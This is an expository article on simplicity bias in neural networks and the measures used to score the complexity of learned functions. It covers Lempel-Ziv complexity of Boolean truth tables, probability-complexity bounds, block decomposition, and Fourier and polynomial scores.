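# Measuring the complexity of functions learned by neural networks

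## Learned functions, simplicity claims and what a complexity measure must specify

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the program gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. Modern networks usually have many more adjustable numbers than examples, so they could fit the examples in a great many ways, most of which would give poor answers on new inputs. Yet trained networks tend to do well on new inputs. One common explanation is that they have a simplicity bias, a tendency to represent or learn functions that score low on some stated measure of complexity.

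That explanation needs a numerical measure of simplicity, and researchers have proposed many, including how well a function's outputs compress, how fast it oscillates, how many linear pieces it has and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. These measures can disagree, and they are not all relevant to the same claim.

### Networks, weights and functions

A network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the total. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With the weights and biases fixed, the network computes one mapping from inputs to outputs, which is its learned function.

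A very small network shows most of what matters here. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

A Boolean function takes bits as input and outputs a single bit. Its truth table is the list of its outputs over all inputs in a fixed order. For example, the "exclusive or" function of two bits outputs 1 exactly when the bits differ, so its truth table over the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is the bit string 0110.

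Training starts from random weights and uses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training set are from the right ones. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of training examples at each step. A network generalizes if it also does well on a test set of inputs not used in training. The generalization gap is the difference between its performance on the training set and the test set.

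Many different weight settings compute the same function. In the example above, swapping h₁ and h₂, along with their weights, would leave the output unchanged. So would multiplying the weights going into h₁ by 10 and dividing the weight coming out of it by 10, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues such symmetries for the common kinds of network. Units in a layer can be reordered if they share the same activation function. How they can be rescaled depends on that function. ReLU units can be rescaled by any positive factor, but tanh units allow only a flip of sign. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d free scaling factors for a hidden layer of d ReLU units. A layer of 40 units therefore has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orderings.

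Rescaling can change a score computed from the weights without changing the function. In the exclusive-or network, the squares of the weights and biases sum to 10 before the rescaling and about 207 after it. Flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution, has the same defect, since a suitable rescaling can make a flat solution sharp. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls weight vectors an "imperfect proxy" for functions. A score computed from weights can still describe the function if it is the minimum over all weight settings that compute that function, or if training reliably picks out one kind of setting, but anyone relying on either condition has to show that it holds.

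### Three claims about simplicity

"Networks favour simple functions" can mean at least three things. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) distinguishes the simplicity of random networks, the simplicity of final predictors and the order in which training reaches different complexities. It also notes that technical notions of simplicity differ across the literature.

**Random weights mostly give simple functions.** This claim is about the architecture and involves no training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, study the map from weight settings to the functions they compute. Drawing weights at random from a stated distribution gives each function f a probability P(f) of appearing, and these probabilities form the prior over functions. To test the claim, one samples weights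 many times, counts how often each function appears, and scores each function for complexity. One then compares how often functions of a given complexity appear with how often they would appear if every function were equally likely. The result holds for the chosen weight distribution and may not hold for another.

**Training finds simple functions first.** Testing this claim requires the same complexity score at many points along a training run. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes evidence that networks progress from linear to nonlinear functions, and that they fit the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying parts (a "spectral" bias). It adds a "distributional" version, in which a network first uses simple statistics of its inputs, such as the average of each class, and later uses higher-order statistics. *Position*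 (2026) points out that neither the spectral nor the distributional version is a straightforward generalization of the other, since the first concerns the learned function and the second concerns the data. It also raises the possibility that networks just learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these may happen to be simple in natural data. A complexity score alone cannot rule this out; that would require data in which the simple pattern is rare and the complicated one is common.

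The claim that a trained network's final function is simpler than others that fit the same data depends heavily on which others it is compared with. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) count the alternatives for Boolean functions of seven variables. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a network that has fitted 64 of them could still label the other 64 in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of those functions are complicated, so the function found by almost any sensible learner will look simple next to one picked uniformly from among them. A more demanding comparison is with random weight settings that happen to fit the data. Those share the trained network's architecture, so any extra simplicity in the trained network must come from training.

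Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, made this more demanding comparison, though for test accuracy rather than simplicity. Guessing weights until some fit is impractical for all but tiny training sets, so they used a random walk through weight settings that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. Once the walk visits the combinations about equally often, they can estimate how many weight settings produce each one from how strongly the walk had to be steered away from it. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the typical weight setting that fitted all of them scored 28.5% on the test set, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, and the gap also generally narrowed with more data across their other architectures and a second dataset.

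Valle Pérez and colleagues extend their simplicity claim from random weights to trained networks by assuming that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error close to uniformly. The accuracy gap of 30 percentage points is hard to reconcile with that assumption when data are scarce, at least for this experiment's networks, whose weights could only be +1 or −1. But higher accuracy does not show that the trained functions were simpler. Showing that would require measuring the complexity of the functions in both groups.

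### The complexity of a function and the capacity of a class

Complexity has a different meaning in classical learning theory, where it is the capacity of a model class, the set of all functions that an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. The VC dimension, for example, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A covering number is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to lie within a fixed distance of at least one of them.

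Capacity is a property of the architecture, so it is the same whichever function a network computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, which has 2,001 weights and biases, and checked that it can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven inputs. Its capacity is therefore close to the maximum, whether it outputs 0 on every input or produces outputs that look random.

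A standard bound, which Mingard and colleagues also use, shows why the difference matters. Fix a finite set H of functions before seeing the data, then draw m training examples independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits all m examples has an error rate on new inputs of at most

$$\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Let m be 64 and δ be 0.05. If H contains all 2¹²⁸ functions, the bound is about 1.43, which guarantees nothing because no error rate exceeds 1. If H contains only the functions that some program of 20 bits or fewer can print, it has fewer than 2²¹ members, and the bound drops to about 0.27. The architecture and the examples are the same in both calculations. A learner with large capacity can therefore still generalize if it reliably learns functions from a short list, and checking whether it does requires a score for individual functions.

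The prior over functions can connect the two ideas. Pakman and colleagues describe a learner that draws random weights until they fit the data. If a single draw produces the target function f with probability P(f), the learner needs about 1/P(f) draws on average and can be treated as choosing from an effective class of about 1/P(f) functions. It therefore needs few examples to learn a function with a high P(f), no matter how many other functions the architecture can compute.

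### Kolmogorov complexity

The 20-bit programs in that calculation come from the most general definition of simplicity available. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The string 01 repeated 64 times has 128 bits, but a short program with a loop can print it. A string of 128 coin flips probably has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Such a program exists for every string, so K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a fixed amount.

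Most strings are complex in this sense, which can be proved by counting. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the strings of length n have a program more than c bits shorter than the string itself. For example, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than 10 bits shorter. The same holds for Boolean functions, because a truth table is a bit string.

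Program length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

This is because one can write an interpreter for B in A. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in B gives a program in A, and the added length does not depend on x. The same works in the other direction. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, remarks that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. But the strings in many neural network experiments are short. An interpreter for a practical language takes far more than 128 bits, so two languages can rank functions with 128-bit truth tables quite differently without contradicting the theorem. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding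 Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) also warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. Researchers disagree about which language to use and whether any has a special claim.

A second problem is that no program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then another program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some number B. Say B is 2,000 and the rest of the program takes 1,000 bits. Writing B takes about 20 more bits, so the whole program is roughly 1,020 bits long. Yet it prints a string that, by construction, no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the program for K cannot exist.

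Compression gives an upper bound on K. A compressed string and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original string, so K is at most their combined length. But failing to compress a string is only weak evidence that its K is high. A short program can generate the digits of π, yet an ordinary compressor shortens them no more than it shortens random digits.

Every practical measure is therefore a substitute for K. Some, such as compressed length, are meant to approximate it. Valle Pérez and colleagues use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases in a string read from left to right. They say there is "nothing fundamental" about this choice and leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world problems. Other measures, such as the steepness of a function, correspond to a different everyday sense of "simple", and a low score on them does not necessarily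 mean that the function has a short program.

### What a measure must specify

Anyone who scores a network has to decide which object to score, over which inputs, and at what resolution.

A complexity measure could be applied to several objects in the exclusive-or network. One is its string of outputs, 0110. Another is its local behaviour, which is that flipping either input bit always flips the output. A third is its geometry when the inputs can be any real numbers. The output is 0 when x₁ + x₂ is negative, rises to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and falls steadily after that, which makes three linear regions (pieces of the input space on which a ReLU network computes a single affine function). One could also measure the weights, the representations (the values that h₁ and h₂ take on a set of inputs), or the code for the data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression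 Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the bits needed to describe a hypothesis to the bits needed to describe the data with its help. By this measure, a complicated function can score better than a very simple one that predicts badly enough, and more data can change which function scores better.

The measured complexity of the same function can change with the range of inputs considered. The exclusive-or network has three linear regions on the whole plane but only two inside the square whose corners are the four Boolean inputs. One can list every seven-bit input but not every image, so for images Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its labels on the training and test sets alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, instead follow the network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points. Most points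 on such a line are blends of two images, so their score describes how the network behaves between data points, where test-set labels give no information. The order in which the inputs are listed also affects the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a truth table, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, although that order is not a property of the function.

Resolution covers how finely one records the outputs and how closely one examines the function between inputs. Suppose the exclusive-or network's answer counts as 1 whenever its output is above 0.5. Multiplying both output weights by 10 makes the function ten times as steep but leaves its answers on the four Boolean inputs unchanged, so it changes a measure of steepness but not a measure that uses only the answers. Zhang and colleagues have to set the number of sample points on each line and the highest polynomial degree they fit, and their score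 does not reflect a wiggle that falls between the sample points. They also compute both a raw score, which grows with the size of the outputs, and a normalised score that removes this dependence.

| Measure | Object scored | Inputs | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Outputs | All Boolean inputs, in a fixed order | One bit per input |
| Frequency, polynomial degree | Outputs | A grid, or lines between points | Sample spacing; highest frequency or degree |
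| Linear region count | Geometry | The whole space, or a line or plane through it | Exact boundaries, or sample spacing |
| Input Jacobian norm | Local behaviour | Chosen data points | Infinitesimal changes, real-valued outputs |
| Average sensitivity | Local behaviour | All Boolean inputs, or a sample | One flipped bit |
| Fourier degree | Outputs | All Boolean inputs | Cut-off for small coefficients |
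| Effective rank | Weights or representations | None for weights; a dataset for representations | Smooth weighting of singular values |
| Intrinsic dimension | Representations or weights | A dataset | Neighbourhood size, or target performance |
| Prequential code length | Code for the data | A labelled dataset, in sequence | Number of labels between retrainings |
| Weight norm | Weights | None | Exact weight values |
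| Formula length | Outputs | All Boolean inputs | Exact match, with a fixed set of operations |

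## Lempel-Ziv complexity of networks with seven Boolean inputs

A network with seven Boolean inputs has only 128 possible input combinations, so a 128-bit truth table fully describes the function it learns. Researchers can measure how well this table compresses and estimate how often random weights produce it. Some of the best-known evidence that random networks have a simplicity bias comes from networks of this size and relies mainly on Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity.

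### Counting phrases

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published the method in 1976. It cuts a string into phrases from left to right. Each phrase grows as long as the same run of bits also starts earlier in the string, and it ends with the first bit that breaks the match. The earlier copy may overlap the phrase. If the string ends during a match, the leftover bits count as one more phrase.

Suppose a function of three bits outputs 1 when x₂ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₃ is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Its truth table, over the inputs 000 to 111, is 00010011.

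- Nothing comes before the first bit, so the first phrase is 0.
- The next bits are 0, 0 and 1. The run 00 also starts at the first bit, but 001 starts nowhere earlier, so the second phrase is 001.
- The bits 0011 remain. The run 001 also starts at the second bit, but 0011 is new, so the third phrase is 0011.

The string therefore has three phrases, 0 · 001 · 0011. Read backwards it is 11001000, which splits into four, 1 · 10 · 01 · 000. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, average the two counts. If N is the number of phrases and n the length of the string, their score is

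$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2(n)\,\frac{N(x_1 \ldots x_n) + N(x_n \ldots x_1)}{2}.$$

The factor log₂(n) is roughly the number of bits needed to specify where an earlier copy begins. The example scores 3 × 3.5 = 10.5, more than its eight bits, so at this size the score is useful for ranking strings but is not a realistic compressed length.

Strings of identical bits have a separate rule. The plain count gives them two phrases whatever their length, but a program that prints n zeros needs little more than the number n, which takes about log₂(n) bits. Dingle and colleagues therefore set the score of these strings to log₂(n), so a constant function of seven inputs scores 7 instead of 14. Every other function scores a multiple of 3.5. At the top of the scale, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Typical Strings* that the scores of random strings cluster near the string's length, which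 is 128 here.

### The probability-complexity bound

Dingle and colleagues also give a reason to expect simple outputs from random inputs to any computable map. Here, an input is a setting of the network's weights, stored to finite precision, and the output is the function the network computes with those weights.

Someone who knows the map could go through every weight setting, tally the resulting functions and so obtain P(f) for each one. They could then give each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard code uses about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits, so a function that appears once in 1,024 draws gets 11 bits. A program that contains the codeword and a description of the map can redo the tally, look up the codeword and print f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is therefore at most −log₂ P(f) plus a constant c that covers the description of the map. Rearranged,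 this is

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}.$$

Because K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an approximation such as the LZ score, and allow for the damage with two constants that depend on the map but not on f:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK_{LZ}(f)+b}.$$

They estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the largest complexity among them, and take b to be about 0 unless sampled data suggest another value. This second formula is a working assumption, not a theorem. They attach five conditions to it:

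- The map has a short description compared with a typical output.
- It has many more inputs than outputs.
- It has a large number of outputs.
- It is nonlinear.
- Most of its outputs are not pseudorandom, meaning bits that a short program generates but a compressor cannot shorten.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet these conditions. The recipe "fill in the weights, then evaluate the network on every input" stays short as the number of inputs grows, whereas the truth table doubles in length with each extra input. A counterexample from Dingle and colleagues shows why the first condition is needed. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied 32-bit inputs by it, and set each output bit according to whether the result was negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were not simpler. The random matrix takes about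 a thousand bits to describe, far more than any output. When they instead built each matrix by repeatedly shifting a single row by one place, simple outputs became more common only if that row was very simple.

The formula gives only an upper bound on a function's probability. Its derivation shows that a probable function has a short program, but doesn't establish the converse. On a general-purpose computer that runs random programs, the shortest program for f is one of the possible inputs, so f must appear with probability at least 2^(−K(f)). A network takes weights as its input rather than programs, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Dingle and colleagues expect most random inputs to give outputs whose probabilities are near the upper bound on a logarithmic scale, while many individual outputs have probabilities far below it.

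The bound also does not prove that networks are biased, since it would still hold if all 2¹²⁸ functions had the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a bias for the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. For a perceptron with seven inputs and no bias term, the number of the 128 possible input strings that give output 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127, provided that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 128 sign patterns gives a different number of ones. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ if one picked truth tables uniformly. They also proved that, in infinitely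 wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the tendency towards truth tables with mostly 0s or mostly 1s. Fink, in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, finds that in layered machines where each node is a Boolean function of all the nodes below it, the bias towards simple outputs becomes exponential as depth increases.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on the network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units that the first section described. They drew its weights at random 10¹⁰ times from one distribution, and 10⁷ times from each of several others, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, 10¹⁰ draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

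Instead a few functions dominated. Ranked from most to least frequent, their probabilities closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

where r is the rank. This puts the most common function at about 1% of all draws and the thousandth at about one in 89,000. The formula has no adjustable constants, and changing the weight distribution barely moved the curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend it to all 2¹²⁸ functions and conclude that P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10¹⁰ draws cannot measure a probability much below 10⁻¹⁰.

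The comparison with complexity used 10⁸ draws and excluded every function that appeared only once, because a single appearance can greatly overstate a function's true probability. All the remaining high-probability functions had low LZ scores. Going from a perceptron to two hidden layers added functions of higher complexity, probably because the perceptron cannot express them, while going from two hidden layers to eight shifted the distribution back towards simple functions.

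This result could be specific to one complexity measure, so they repeated the analysis with four others. The table gives all five measures for the function from the worked example.

| Measure | How to compute it | Score of 00010011 |
|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity | Mean phrase count times log₂ of the length | 10.5 |
| Entropy | −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the fraction of ones | 0.95 |
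| Boolean expression complexity | Simplify the function to an OR of ANDs and count the operations | 3 |
| Generalization complexity | Fraction of one-bit changes to the input that change the output, plus the same fraction for two-bit changes | 5/12 + 7/12 = 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | Fraction of inputs where changing some single bit changes the output | 7/8 |

The first term of generalization complexity is average sensitivity, up to a scaling factor. The count of Boolean operations is not always the smallest possible, because expressions are restricted to ORs of ANDs. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃) has three operations, but the equivalent expression x₂ AND (x₁ OR x₃) has two.

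Probability fell as complexity rose on all five measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the measures in scatter plots, without correlation coefficients, and concluded that all five correlate but detect different regularities. Entropy is the weakest measure. A truth table with low entropy has few ones or few zeros, so it also has a low LZ score, but a low LZ score does not imply low entropy. For example, the alternating table 0101… has an LZ score of only 21 and the maximum entropy of 1. To check that entropy alone did not explain their results, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller network on targets with exactly 64 ones. Its error on new inputs still varied widely, and rose with both the LZ score and the generalization complexity of the target.

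They then tried a larger case, a four-layer convolutional network (the standard design for images) on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 images with two classes, too many to estimate probabilities by counting repeats. They instead estimated them with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that very wide random networks approach. The more probable labellings had lower critical sample ratios. For images, this ratio is the fraction of pictures with a nearby input that the network labels differently. The test supports a bias towards functions that rarely change label. It provides little evidence about program length, since a function can have few boundaries between labels and still need a long program to describe where they are.

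### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results do not show that the bias is why trained networks generalize. The bias of random ReLU networks barely changes with the spread of their weights, so it is hard to weaken the bias and test whether performance suffers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint cited in the first section, avoids this problem by using tanh units, which squash their total to a value between −1 and 1. In a deep tanh network with large random weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

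The networks had ten layers of 40 units, and the standard deviation of their weights, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8. Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are estimated to be about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this bias is not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions with K = 120 are then, taken together, about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely as those with K = 20. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ_w = 1 and one heavily weighted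 towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

This difference carried over to training. They trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made far more errors. These networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the most common function at σ_w = 1 was usually simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. In another experiment, with 100 training inputs and 10⁴ samples, the σ_w = 8 networks never fitted the data with a function of complexity below about 70, and the σ_w = 1 networks never did so with one above about 70.

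Changing σ_w also changes the initial weights, so the extra errors might arise because gradient descent works poorly when those weights are large. A calculation by Mingard and colleagues that leaves out gradient descent is good evidence against this explanation. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For each complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by the probability that a random network has that complexity. The result reproduced the main features of the distribution of complexities among trained networks, for both values of σ_w and several targets. It doesn't establish how closely training matches random sampling in general, and the accuracy gap that Pakman and colleagues measured on handwritten digits suggests that the match can be poor.

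Larger σ_w and greater depth also raised test error on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Replacing 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones made the target more complex and narrowed the gap between the networks. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity for these images by the critical sample ratio, so the results have the same limitation as the earlier CIFAR-10 test.

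### Input order

The order of the inputs can change the LZ score substantially, even for functions that just copy one input bit to the output. The seven functions of this kind differ only in how the inputs are named, so a network that draws all its first-layer weights from one distribution produces them equally often. With the inputs in numerical order, the functions that copy the first or last bit have three phrases and score 21, while the other five have four phrases and score 28. If a is near 1, the input order alone makes the bound for those five about 2⁷ = 128 times lower.

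If the inputs could be listed in any order, the score would be meaningless, because any function with 64 ones, however irregular, could be made to score 21 by listing first the inputs that give 0. Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that an order with a simple description, such as numerical order, has a negligible effect. This is right for Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can convert one simple order into another, but only approximately right for the LZ score. Although a discrepancy of 7 matters little across a range of more than 100, it makes fine rankings among the simplest functions unreliable.

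### Short strings and the block decomposition method

Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, argues that compressors of the Lempel-Ziv family are ineffective on strings shorter than 1,000 bits and essentially measure repetition. Part of this complaint is about checksums and other file-format overhead, which the 1976 phrase count does not have. But the score does have low resolution at 128 bits, because it takes only a few dozen values across 2¹²⁸ functions.

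The alternative that Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, propose is the block decomposition method. It starts from a very large calculation. They ran huge numbers of small Turing machines (minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape), almost ten trillion of them in the case of machines with five states and two symbols, and recorded how often each short string came out. The score of a short string, CTM, is −log₂ of that frequency. To score a longer string, one cuts it into blocks and computes

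$$BDM(s) = \sum_i \left[\,CTM(s_i) + \log_2 n_i\,\right],$$

where the sum runs over the distinct blocks s_i and n_i is the number of times each occurs. In their own example, a 12-bit window slides along an alternating string of 18 bits. It finds 010101010101 four times and 101010101010 three times. Each block has a CTM of 26.99, so the total is 26.99 + 26.99 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 ≈ 57.6.

In very short strings, the method can detect structure that compressors miss. Zenil and colleagues give the example 001010110101, which looks random although many small machines print it. This benefit largely disappears at the length of a truth table. A total of 57.6 bits is far too high for a trivially regular 18-bit string, and they acknowledge that overlapping blocks lead to overestimates. Non-overlapping blocks have another defect, because shuffling them does not change the score.

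Erturk and colleagues found a more serious problem with the version that uses separate blocks. Across 10,000 strings of 200 bits, the number of distinct 12-bit blocks predicted the score almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). CTM values for 12-bit blocks only range from about 26 to 38, and repeating a block adds at most a few bits, so the total depends mostly on how many distinct blocks there are. The score therefore retains very little of the information from the Turing machines. A 128-bit truth table has ten such blocks, so the same should be true of its score.

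These measures are generally difficult to judge because simple strings are so rare that random sampling never finds them, and comparisons on real data depend on which data one picks. Their paper also addresses this problem. They keep a series of strings with increasingly strict complexity thresholds, and each string must stay below its own threshold. At every step they flip one random bit in each string and undo the flip if it would take the string above its threshold. When a string also meets the next, stricter threshold, it swaps places with the string there. The fraction of steps on which this happens estimates how much smaller the set of strings meeting the stricter threshold is, and multiplying these fractions along the series gives the size of even the rarest sets. For 30-bit strings, the results agreed with a complete listing of all 2³⁰.

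Three of their findings bear on the seven-bit experiments.

The number of strings with LZ score K grows roughly as 2^K over much of the range, for strings of 64 to 640 bits. The explanation for the flat distribution over complexity relies on this growth. Mingard and colleagues had to extrapolate it to low scores because none of their 10⁸ random strings scored that low.

Flipping one bit of a 200-bit string changed the 1976 Lempel-Ziv score by 7.8 on average, or about one phrase, when every level of complexity was given equal weight. It changed the score from the better-known 1978 version by 36. Getting one input wrong will therefore not usually move a network from simple to complex on the 1976 score.

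The 1976 LZ score also ordered strings much as context tree weighting does, a quite different method that adds up the number of bits needed to encode each bit given the ones before it. Most of the strings that the block decomposition method scored as simple also had low LZ scores, while the reverse held less often. So on longer strings the LZ score appears to be the more general of the two. However, none of these comparisons involves true Kolmogorov complexity, and measures that all depend on repetition can agree with one another and still miss the same kinds of structure.

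### Regular strings that look random

The digits of π are the standard example of such a blind spot. The complexity theorist Paul Vitányi defends compressors on the assumption that natural data mainly contain regularities a good compressor can find. Zenil quotes this defence and rejects it. Whoever is right, the truth tables of random networks are not natural data, so the assumption needs checking for them.

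The plots from Valle Pérez and colleagues partly test whether random weights often produce functions with short programs but random-looking tables. Such functions would appear with high probability and high LZ scores, and none did. This rules out common functions of that kind but not rare ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues also used functions from randomly drawn networks as training targets. The trained networks did better than random guessing even on targets with the maximum LZ score, but no better than guessing on truly random targets. The first group of targets must therefore contain regularities that help a network generalize and that the LZ score does not capture.

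### Simple functions with low probability

The opposite mismatch occurs when random weights rarely or never produce a function with a low score. The exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, which ignores the other five inputs, has an LZ score of 28, the same as most functions that copy a single bit. A perceptron cannot compute it, so its probability under random perceptron weights is zero.

For functions that a network can compute, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), by Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, traces low probability to the complexity of the inputs, which here are the weight settings. Say a weight setting w takes L bits to store. Then 2^L · P(f) settings compute f, and one can specify any of them by describing f and giving its position in the list of those settings. Up to a constant, this means

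$$K(w) \le K(f) + L + \log_2 P(f), \quad \text{or} \quad P(f) \ge 2^{-K(f) - (L - K(w))}.$$

L − K(w) is the number of bits by which w can be compressed. A typical random weight setting is almost incompressible, so the function it computes has a probability close to 2^(−K(f)). If the probability of f is lower than this by a factor of 2^10, every weight setting that computes f must be compressible by about ten bits, for instance because many of its weights repeat the same few values.

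The counting argument in the first section shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings are that compressible. So the functions more than about ten bits below the bound together account for roughly a thousandth of the weight settings. Sampling rarely finds any particular one of these functions. The plots by Valle Pérez and colleagues leave out every function that appeared only once in 10⁸ draws, so they cannot show how many functions lie that far below the bound.

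## Frequency and polynomial degree of random and trained networks

A network that takes real numbers has too many possible inputs to list in a truth table, so researchers evaluate it at a finite set of points, on a regular grid or along straight lines, and measure how rapidly the outputs change. One common method writes the outputs as a sum of waves or polynomials and counts the function as simple if the sum consists mostly of low-frequency waves or low-degree polynomials.

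### Scoring a grid of outputs

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared networks with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one output. They evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of evenly spaced points, treated the outputs as a greyscale picture, and scored it in three ways.

The Fourier score comes from a discrete Fourier transform, which writes the picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, the number of cycles it completes across the grid in each direction, and a magnitude |f̃(k)|. The score is the average frequency, weighted by magnitude:

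$$C_{Fourier}(f) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k \rVert}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}.$$

In one dimension, a function with magnitude 3 at frequency 1 and magnitude 1 at frequency 9 has a score of (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3. A single wave of frequency 3 has the same score, so the score alone does not show whether a function mixes slow and fast variation. In the supplement to *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the spectra of their random networks always had a single peak.

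The Fourier score rates a straight ramp as more complex than one full sine wave because the transform treats the grid as one period of a repeating pattern. The ramp therefore appears to jump back to its starting value at the edge, and reproducing that jump requires many high-frequency waves. A ramp sampled at 64 points scores about 8.7, while the sine wave scores 1.

The polynomial score avoids this problem. It replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, which start with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x and continue by the rule

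$$T_{k+1}(x) = 2x\,T_k(x) - T_{k-1}(x).$$

The second-order Chebyshev polynomial, for example, is T₂ = 2x² − 1. These polynomials oscillate more between x = −1 and x = 1 as their order k grows. The score is again an average, here of k weighted by the magnitude of the coefficients, and a linear function through the origin scores exactly 1.

For the compression score, Teney and colleagues rounded the outputs to ten levels spread over the function's range, read the grid column by column, and applied Lempel-Ziv compression. Reading the grid along a zigzag or a spiral made little difference. None of the three scores changes when all outputs double, so they depend on a function's shape regardless of its size.

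### Random networks with different activations

Teney and colleagues examined untrained networks with random weights. They varied the depth from one to six layers and widened the weight distribution in steps. Nearly every ReLU network scored low on all three measures, whatever its depth or weight size. With GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, scores rose slightly as depth or weight size grew. Scores rose steeply with both depth and weight size for networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units, the last of which have a bell-shaped activation function.

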